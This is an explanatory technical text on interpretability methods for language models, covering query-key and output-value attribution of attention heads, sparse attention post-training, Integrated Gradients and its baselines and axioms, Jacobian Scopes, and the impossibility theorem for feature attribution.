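An induction score identifies a pattern without explaining what in the two vectors made them match. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the match using the score before softmax. For attention from position $i$ to position $j$, this score is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the positions' vectors and $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ combines the query and key matrices. The score is bilinear, meaning that if either vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the scores the parts would get separately.

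A sparse autoencoder supplies the parts, which are features, a constant bias $b$ and a reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. If feature $f_m$ has activation $a_m$ at the query position and feature $f_n$ has activation $c_n$ at the key position, multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m,n} a_m c_n \left(f_m^\top W_{QK}\, f_n\right) + \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon.$$

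Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features. Query-key (QK) attribution sorts these terms by size to show which pairs produced the score.

Suppose a head attends from "Aunt" to an earlier "Sally", with two active features at each position. The table multiplies the features' activations, shown in brackets, by interaction strengths that already include the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The activations and interaction strengths are invented.

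| Feature at "Aunt" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally" (3) | "First name" at "Sally" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Current word is Aunt" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| "A name comes next" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |

The four pairs add up to 4.1. If the bias and error terms contribute another 0.6, the score is 4.7, and the top-left pair accounts for almost two thirds of it. The head attends to "Sally" mainly because it is an aunt's name, and to a lesser extent because it is a name.

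The sum is always exact, but it is informative only when the error terms are small and the feature labels are right. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key matrices with position, so part of the score comes from positional information that no feature in the residual stream represents.

Output-value (OV) attribution does the same for what the head copies. For a given attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, the head's output depends linearly on the vector at the attended position. A feature $f_n$ at that position contributes $\alpha_{ij}\, c_n\, (g^\top W_O W_V f_n)$ in the direction of an output feature $g$, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices. If the largest term pairs the input feature "current token is Sally" with the output feature "say Sally", the head is copying the name. Comparing these terms across heads shows which heads carried the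 information.

### The "Aunt Sally" case

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on a prompt, traced this answer to the earlier "Sally". The graph did not show why the model attended to that word, because it treated the attention weights as given.

Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carried the name, and that their scores came from two kinds of match. One favoured any name, and the other favoured names of aunts and uncles. The heads that marked the first "Sally" as an aunt's name paired "first name" features at "Sally" with features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". They moved the information that the previous word was "Aunt" into the "Sally" position. These are the two steps of the induction circuit, operating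 on features instead of exact tokens.

To test the account, they scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where selected heads computed their attention scores, leaving the features unchanged for the rest of the model. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This is much stronger evidence than the attribution alone, because it shows that the answer depended on the match. However, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention of the heads they were not changing, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

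This picture is simplified, as a longer name shows. When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", the model adds "Sue". One match pairs a "Mary" feature with a "token after Mary" feature, another pairs features for an aunt's name at both positions, and the two matches barely interact. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, because several other pairs also contribute.

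### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Luger and colleagues present four cases, each harder to interpret than the last. The first is an induction head for rhyme. In a poem, it attends from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. QK attribution pairs a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. OV attribution pairs "current token is a line break" with "say a line break", as in literal copying. The head is therefore flexible only in where it attends. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The induction score can miss all of these because it counts only repeated tokens.

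One early-layer head has three unrelated jobs. Earlier work had identified it as one of the heads that track the width of a line of text, and it attends from one line break to the previous one. It also joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the pieces of years, which the tokeniser splits after the first digit. In 1776, for example, it attends from "776" to "1". The three jobs form separate clusters in the PCA plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs.

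The patterns and attributions suggested that the head's third job covered all years from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried the years one by one in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Without this test, the description of the rule would have been wrong.

The third head was already known to help select answers to multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues had asked the model when the Second World War ended and traced its choice of 1945 to heads that respond to a "correct answer" feature. They checked this by weakening the feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one. Yet none of the texts where the third head attends most strongly is a multiple-choice question. On ordinary text, it seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as a speaker's name in a dialogue.

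The PCA plots for the answer-selection head show one continuous cloud, so Luger and colleagues compared features after passing them through the head's key matrix. After this step, the neighbours of the "correct answer" feature were other features for relevant content, even though these are nearly at right angles to it in the residual stream. In the three-job head, the neighbours of a year feature were all about years. The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, very general job, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they lack a description precise enough to test against every example.

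The last head seems to attend to the odd one out. From "Madrid" it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with 20% expected by chance. They call this behaviour same-set suppression.

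The head's weights explain the result. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. With averages subtracted, the similarity between a country's query and the keys for its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with +0.01 for foreign cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the relationship.

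The head's behaviour is much less clear on natural text. Some strong examples have nothing to do with places, and others involve places from a single region. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head's attention weight from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase was 0.87. An earlier head had copied Zambian features from the name of a Zambian charity into the position of "a", which a map of the later head alone could not have shown. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, which is consistent with suppression. But with 51 other African countries the median was only 0.27, so being a different country from Zambia explains only part of the original 0.87.

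### A role on one task and a role on all text

Researchers who studied only one task would have mislabelled three of these heads. The line-width head also does other things, the answer-selection head does something broader, and the odd-one-out rule fits the sentences written to test it better than it fits ordinary text. When a study reports that a head performs a certain function, it is safest to limit the claim to the prompts tested.

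Some heads play the same role across different kinds of input. Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend more strongly when a statement is correct and others that attend more strongly when it is wrong. The same heads distinguished a yellow banana from a red one and 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, though two kinds of statement are a small sample. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

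More tests on the same task may not solve the problem. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a set of five heads damaged arithmetic with clock times far more than other tasks. Restoring the leading head's normal activations at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. A further test showed that this head carried general context from the prompt rather than the portable instruction to add that these results might suggest. Copying its state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, while a control in which both prompts required the same operation gave 1.338. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and other components may still carry such an instruction.

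The head may also be the wrong unit to study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each learned feature could draw on several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that models spread some jobs across heads, although Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

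### Looking for a chosen feature

QK attribution depends on a trained dictionary of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid this by choosing a feature in advance and comparing cases where query and key match on it with cases where they do not:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}].$$

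If the two conditions differ only in the feature, everything else cancels in the subtraction. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its main directions, then shows where the feature lies in the query and key spaces and how many dimensions it takes up.

Some attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B pick out items of a requested category from a list. In these heads, fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each took up one dimension. Swapping the keys' coordinates in these five dimensions moved attention from one item to another, for example from a fruit to an animal, much more effectively than swapping five random dimensions. Some of the attention did not move, so the heads must also use something else.

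They also gave the model lists of objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held the jam. Some heads found the box using the object's place in the list, which took up two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took up nine or ten. Swapping both components moved most of the attention to another box. Since the attention score is a sum, they could also plot how much of it came from order, identity and neither. In one example, order partly favoured a wrong box, an error that a reader could easily miss in the final weights.

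The main limitation of this method is that someone has to think of the feature first. Researchers could use it to confirm the odd-one-out geometry, but it would not have led them to look for it. Jermyn and colleagues tried to find matching query and key features without specifying them in advance. In nearly all their variations, about a thousand induction features accounted for almost all of the reconstructed attention patterns, which were often not accurate enough.

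### Competition between positions

QK attribution and Lee and colleagues' method both explain scores, not the weights that softmax computes from them. These weights depend only on the differences between scores. If the largest pair in the "Aunt" table contributed 3.0 at every earlier position as well as at "Sally", it would still have the largest attribution, but removing it would leave every weight unchanged.

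To explain why a head chose one position, a researcher also has to explain why the other positions scored lower. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions, including negative ones, for those positions, but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends to A if it is present and to B otherwise. The head only has to score A higher than B, and someone who studies one pair of tokens at a time would never see the rule. Luger and colleagues do not know how common such heads are.

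### Training a model to attend less

Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to every connection between two positions in a trained model. A closed gate sets the connection to exactly zero. The model is then trained further to keep as few gates open as possible while the prediction loss stays below a chosen limit. If the loss rises above that limit, the pressure to close gates eases automatically.

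GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues looked for the heads that carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". They found more than forty in the original GPT-2 and five in the sparse one. When the model copied a sequence, the number of heads that accounted for 90% of its preference for the right letter fell from 61 to 9. On other tasks the number of heads sometimes fell much less, by a factor of between 1.4 and 4.5.

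Performance fell only slightly. The team allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo, so the typical probability given to the correct next token fell by about 2% and 4%. OLMo largely kept its benchmark results. The extra training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on one H100 graphics processor. However, the experiments used short texts, only 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. A preliminary test on a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a context of 8,192 tokens found almost no decline in retrieval, but many current uses involve far longer texts.

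The sparse model also works differently from the original. On two standard tasks, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in the original GPT-2 and the sparse version. Attention to the beginning-of-sequence token nearly disappeared from layer 5 onwards, presumably because a head with closed gates no longer needs an attention sink. An explanation of the sparse model is therefore weak evidence about the original, and a developer who wants users to benefit from the simpler circuits would have to deploy the sparse version.

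## Scoring input tokens with Integrated Gradients

An attention map shows only one of the ways a token can affect the answer. Integrated Gradients instead treats the whole model as a single function from input to output and divides a change in the output among the input tokens. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method. Integrated Gradients needs the model's gradients, and therefore its weights, but no changes to the model.

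### From one gradient to many

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one input number changes slightly. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives a simple attribution score, input times gradient. This is exact for a linear model but can fail once the output has levelled off. Take the function

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

at the point (1, 1). The inputs sum to 2, so the output is at its maximum of 1, and a slight change in either input leaves it there. Both gradients are 0, and so are both scores, although the output would have been 0 if both inputs had been 0. A language model can behave in a similar way when a prompt contains several clues to the same answer and weakening any one of them makes almost no difference.

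Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$ and collects gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front of it is the change in input $i$ from its baseline value.

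The path in the example starts at the baseline (0, 0) and runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient for each input is 1 until the sum reaches 1, at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5 and each input changes by 1, so each input scores 0.5. The two scores add up to the whole rise in the output from 0 to 1.

A computer approximates the integral with $m$ steps, and the original version uses the gradient at the right-hand end of each step:

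$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With 20 steps, nine points lie before the kink and the tenth falls on it. If the software sets the gradient there to 0, each input scores 9/20, or 0.45, and the total is 0.90 instead of 1. With 200 steps, each input scores 99/200 and the total is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

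### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that distinguished a faulty attribution method from a faulty model, so they began with axioms, properties that any good method should have. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. In the example above, the plain gradient violates this axiom if only one input changes and its final value is where the function is flat. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that give the same output on every input. Two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it because they replace gradients with larger finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold.

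Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never affects the output scores 0. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. The most useful axiom in practice is completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

The proof is short. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the path. By the chain rule, its slope is

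$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores.

The proof assumes that the output has no jumps and that the gradient exists at almost every point on the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a simple exception. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs entirely along the kink, so the scores are undefined. Moving the baseline slightly makes them defined but unstable. With a baseline of (0.1, 0), the first input is larger until the endpoint and gets the whole change of 0.9, while with a baseline of (0, 0.1), the second input gets it all.

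The 2017 paper also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Later work, including *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), found counterexamples to several uniqueness claims like this one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved that the method is unique under other sets of axioms. One set combines linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity.

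Even so, methods that satisfy reasonable axioms can disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the path after the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input half, because it switches inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect over all orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

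### Scoring a prompt

For a language model, the input $x$ is the list of token embeddings. In GPT-2 Small, "The capital of France is" has five tokens with 768 numbers each, so $x$ contains 3,840 numbers. A researcher chooses a target, a baseline, a path and a number of steps, then runs the model forwards and backwards at each step. The formula produces a signed value for each number in $x$, and adding up a token's 768 values gives its score.

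Suppose the target is the logit for " Paris" minus the logit for " Berlin", and this difference is 6.0 on the real prompt and 1.0 at the baseline. By completeness, the scores should sum to 5.0. If "France" scores 3.1, "capital" 1.2 and the other three tokens 0.3 in total, the sum is 4.6. The missing 0.4 is 8% of the change, so the researcher should use more steps and check again. Using more steps will not attribute the baseline's 1.0 to any token, because the scores cover only the change from the baseline.

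Some researchers take the length of each token's vector of scores instead of the sum, which can change the ranking. If embeddings had two dimensions, a token with scores of 0.9 and −0.5 would have a sum of 0.4 and a length of 1.03, while a token with scores of 0.4 and 0.3 would have a larger sum, 0.7, but a smaller length, 0.5. Lengths also don't show whether a token raised or lowered the target, and they no longer add up to the change in the output.

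Two open-source libraries automate most of this scoring. Captum is a general attribution library for models built in PyTorch, and Inseq specialises in models that generate text. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists GPT-2 and Llama among the models that Inseq supports. With either library, the user still has to choose which question to investigate.

The original paper shows how scores can help with debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a model to predict what type of answer a question called for. The scores showed that the model sensibly treated "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, but had also learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. An accuracy test could easily have missed this spurious rule.

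### Choosing the target

The simplest target is the logit of one token. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an input token can score high for " Paris" by raising the logits of all cities. Using the difference between two logits as the target removes any effect they share. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used the difference between two labels' logits to study which tokens make Phi-3 models label a text as an evaluation rather than real deployment, with all-zero embeddings as the baseline and 50 steps. It also set the contributions of the instructions to zero to isolate the text itself. The remaining scores may no longer sum to the full change after this step, so completeness has to be checked before it.

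*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how much such choices matter, using OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. The ranking of the prompt tokens changed depending on whether the method explained an output token's logit, log-probability or probability, with rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 between the rankings. Unlike the logit, the log-probability depends on every competing token.

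Generated text is also a problem because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", so they may score high, but "black" is the reason the sentence says "noir" and not another colour. Nguyen found that the model's earlier output received 29% of the total absolute score, compared with 25% for the user's question. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens, especially the beginning-of-sequence token, which is also the usual attention sink.

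Someone investigating an invented fact in a summary could see high scores on the preceding words of the summary and wrongly conclude that the source document played no part. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. To avoid it, a researcher can keep the generated words at their real embeddings throughout the path, so that only the prompt receives scores. This changed nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens. To explain a whole answer, the researcher uses the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities as the target and again holds the answer fixed. According to Nguyen, Captum and Inseq typically explain one token at a time and assign scores to the earlier output.

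### When completeness fails

Completeness is less dependable in mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss, where a router picks the experts for each token. As the embeddings move along the path, the router may switch experts and make the output jump, and gradients don't capture that change. For example, a function that is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it has a gradient of 0 everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients would give its input a score of 0 even though the output rose by 1.

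In OLMoE, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps did not reliably reduce it. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real prompt, the gap fell steadily from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. But the scores then describe a model that cannot change experts, so they leave out any effect a token has through the choice of expert.

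A ranking can still be useful when the gap is large. In 91% of cases, removing the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest did more damage than removing tokens in random order, and the size of the gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did on this test. Completeness is therefore a check on the calculation, but weak evidence of whether the top-ranked tokens matter.

### Choosing the baseline

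Every score describes a change from the baseline to the prompt, so a different baseline gives the answer to a different question.

| Baseline | What the scores compare the prompt with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero embeddings | No token content at any position | The model never met this input in training |
| Padding tokens | Filler of the same length | The model may not treat padding as missing text |
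| Average embedding | A typical token at every position | The average may not be close to any word |
| Random text | Unrelated content | The scores depend on which text was drawn |
| Another prompt | One specific alternative | Tokens that the two prompts share score 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no information and gives an output close to zero. For text they chose all-zero embeddings, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Their text models were a question classifier and an LSTM-based translation system, so this argument may not hold for current language models.

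*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, used a padding baseline but kept the template and special tokens in place. When a researcher interpolates the input embeddings, any token that is the same in the baseline and the prompt scores 0, because the distance in the formula is 0. This baseline would have kept the formatting tokens out of Nguyen's totals. The 2026 study used only eight integration steps, though, compared with the usual 20 to 300.

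If the baseline for the France prompt is "The capital of Germany is", only "France" can receive a nonzero score. By completeness, that score equals the full difference between the two outputs, whatever the path, so two ordinary runs of the model would give the same number without any gradients. "Capital" scores 0 because it is the same in both prompts, even if the model used it. Integrated Gradients is informative only when several tokens differ from the baseline, because it then divides the difference in output among them.

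### Points that are not words

During training, a language model processes only the embeddings of real tokens. The point halfway between the embedding of "France" and the zero vector does not correspond to any token, and Integrated Gradients moves every token in the input to such a point at once. These inputs are out of distribution, so the gradients there may reveal little about how the model handles real text.

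Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. Starting from the embedding of a word such as "good", the method chooses the next point on the path from the nearest words. It then adjusts the chosen word's embedding so that no coordinate moves away from the baseline, and repeats the search from the chosen word. They tested the method on three BERT-type models that judged the sentiment of reviews, using three datasets. It beat plain Integrated Gradients and the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. With DistilBERT on short film reviews, blanking out the top 20% of words changed the log-probability of the predicted label by an average of −1.26, compared with −0.95 for Integrated Gradients.

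Staying near real words may not fully explain this improvement. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between closeness to real words and the log-probability score averaged only 0.32. A path of real words can also pass through meaningless sentences, because each word moves to its own neighbours independently of the others. Sanyal and Ren suggest taking the meaning of the whole sentence into account.

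Their method also complicates the completeness check, because adding steps makes the path longer instead of filling in its gaps, so the error grows. Inserting midpoints between existing points instead reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9% after three rounds. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) first takes evenly spaced points on the straight line, then looks for words near each one.

Another approach is to train the model to recognise missing tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position, and takes the mask embedding as the baseline. Unlike the zero vector, this baseline has a meaning the model has learned. The paper's claim that the whole path is familiar to the model seems too strong, because the model is trained on masks and real tokens, not on points between them. GPT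 and LLaMA have no mask token, so this baseline is not available for them.

### Starting from a later layer

Researchers can also apply the formula to the activations at some layer in place of the input embeddings. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, do this at every layer of a transformer. If $x^{(l)}$ holds the activations at layer $l$ and $x'^{(l)}$ is a baseline for that layer, the score of position $t$ is

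$$R_t^{(l)} = \sum_j \big(x_{t,j}^{(l)} - x'^{(l)}_{t,j}\big)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,j}^{(l)}(\alpha_k)},$$

where $j$ runs over the dimensions and $x^{(l)}(\alpha_k)$ is the $k$-th point on the path. Comparing layers shows at which depth a position starts to matter. Mersha and Kalita then combine these scores with the gradients of the attention weights to include interactions between tokens. They report more faithful results than established methods on several classification tasks, using BERT and similar models and an image model, but no large generative ones.

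As with attention maps, a score at a later layer applies to a position, not to the word shown there. Each layer also needs its own baseline, and an interpolated activation may be just as unlike the normal inputs to the layers above it as an interpolated embedding is. Completeness holds for the scores at each layer but not necessarily for the combined map. Another extension scores the connections between components and is part of circuit tracing.

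### Jacobian Scopes

If the path causes the trouble, one option is to drop it. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, return to the gradient at the real prompt but consider several targets. Let $y$ be the model's final vector, after the last normalisation, and let the Jacobian $J_t$ be the matrix of rates at which the entries of $y$ change with the embedding of token $t$. The influence of the token is

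$$\text{Influence}_t = \| v^\top J_t \|_2,$$

the largest change along a direction $v$ that a small nudge of fixed size to the embedding could cause. One backward pass gives this number for all tokens, whereas Integrated Gradients with 20 steps needs about 20 times as much computation.

The three Scopes differ only in $v$. Semantic Scope uses the stored vector of a chosen output token, so the influence equals the length of the gradient of that token's logit. In one prompt for LLaMA-3.2 1B, it traced the prediction "liberal" to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South".

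Fisher Scope covers the whole probability distribution. It uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the distribution most, which is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix

$$W^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) W,$$

where $W$ holds the stored vectors of all output tokens and $p$ their probabilities. It suits translation, where several continuations may be equally good. On LLaMA-3.2 1B this direction accounted for only about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, but adding up to 255 further directions barely improved the results.

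Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. The logits are $Wy$, so lengthening $y$ scales them all up and makes the distribution more peaked. The resulting scores show which tokens affect the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues recommend the method for sequences of numbers, where the model may spread its probability over about 20 neighbouring values and the logit of any one value reveals little. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a chaotic series, the most influential parts of the history were those that resembled the most recent values.

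To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage requires the earlier context, and IWSLT2017 contains German sentences with English translations. They replaced the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and averaged the change in the log-probability of the correct word. Lower scores are better. These are the results for the larger models:

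| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, translation | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.29 | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.69 | −0.61 | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.50 | −1.34 |
| Input times gradient | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.39 | −1.11 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
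| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −0.78 | −1.34 | −1.01 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −0.76 | −1.55 | −1.20 | −1.78 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −0.80 | −1.41 | −1.15 | −1.81 | −1.20 |

Integrated Gradients did much better than random order everywhere. On LLaMA-3.2 3B it was well behind input times gradient, which needs only one gradient, while on Qwen the two were level. It came first on translation with Gemma-3 4B. Including three smaller models, the best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations. This comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because it takes the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods, and selects them on the same passages used for the test. Many of the differences are small.

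The Gemma results depend on how the test removes tokens. Integrated Gradients had its one win on Gemma-3 4B translation, where it scored −1.34. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding, its score there went to −0.42, behind Temperature Scope at −0.48. Its clearest loss, on LLaMA-3.2 3B, remained with padding, where it scored −0.77 on LAMBADA against −1.32 for input times gradient.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues use an appendix to plot the gradients at different points on the path for the "Columbia" prompt. At the real input, the gradients necessarily match Semantic Scope. Near the zero baseline, at $\alpha \approx 0.01$, they are very large and concentrated on the first few positions, and influence falls roughly exponentially after that. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks. Around the middle of the path, function words such as "and" often rank highest.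 Because Integrated Gradients averages over all these points, early tokens get high scores and "Columbia" is hard to pick out.

This is a plausible explanation for the poor results on LLaMA, but it is based on one prompt. The tests also ran Integrated Gradients with 20 steps and scored each token by the length of its score vector instead of the signed sum. Large positive and negative scores within a token cancel in a sum but not in a length, so the usual version, which uses the sum, might be less affected by the extreme gradients near the baseline. Running that version on the same passages with more steps would show how much of the problem comes from the path.

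The Scopes also bring back the problem that Integrated Gradients was designed to solve. At (1, 1) in the first example, $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ has levelled off and its gradient is 0, so Semantic Scope would give both inputs an influence of 0. The benchmark results suggest that for these models and tasks, levelling off usually did less harm than a path through meaningless inputs.

### The impossibility theorem

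Even with a better path, a positive score does not imply that increasing a feature would increase the output, and a score of 0 does not imply that the feature does not matter, although people often read scores this way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this limitation applies to any method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

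For a model with one input, the Integrated Gradients score equals the total change in output from the baseline, so it does not show how the output would respond to a further small increase in the input. For example, two models could each have a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 2 and is still rising at the actual input. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2.1 at an input of 0.9, then falls to 2 at the actual input. Completeness gives the input a score of 2 in both models, but increasing it slightly would raise A's output and lower B's.

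The theorem generalises this. A user wants to tell apart two possible behaviours of the model when one feature varies within a small interval around its actual value. The theorem assumes that the baseline can take values outside that interval, which is normally true of a zero baseline. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in either way inside the interval and follow a simple piecewise linear function outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. For any score and any behaviour near the input, there is then a model with both, because its shape between the baseline and the interval can be adjusted to produce that score.

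Consider any test that decides between the two behaviours from the scores alone. Let its specificity be its worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is true, and its sensitivity the same for the second. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the scores provide no guarantee better than chance.

This is a worst-case result, and training might produce only well-behaved models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets but not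 on the images. None of the networks was a language model, so the experiments do not show how often the scores are misleading for language models.

The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, the scores identify its behaviour exactly. For a sufficiently small change to the input, the plain gradient is reliable. But even for simple functions of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, Bilodeau and colleagues describe a setting where the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

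Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients is not complete on a mixture-of-experts model, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. But violating an assumption of the proof does not make the scores any more informative about nearby changes.

The dependable alternative is to query the model repeatedly. Suppose the output cannot change faster than a rate $L$, and a user wants to know whether varying one feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. With $n$ random trials, Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

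$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

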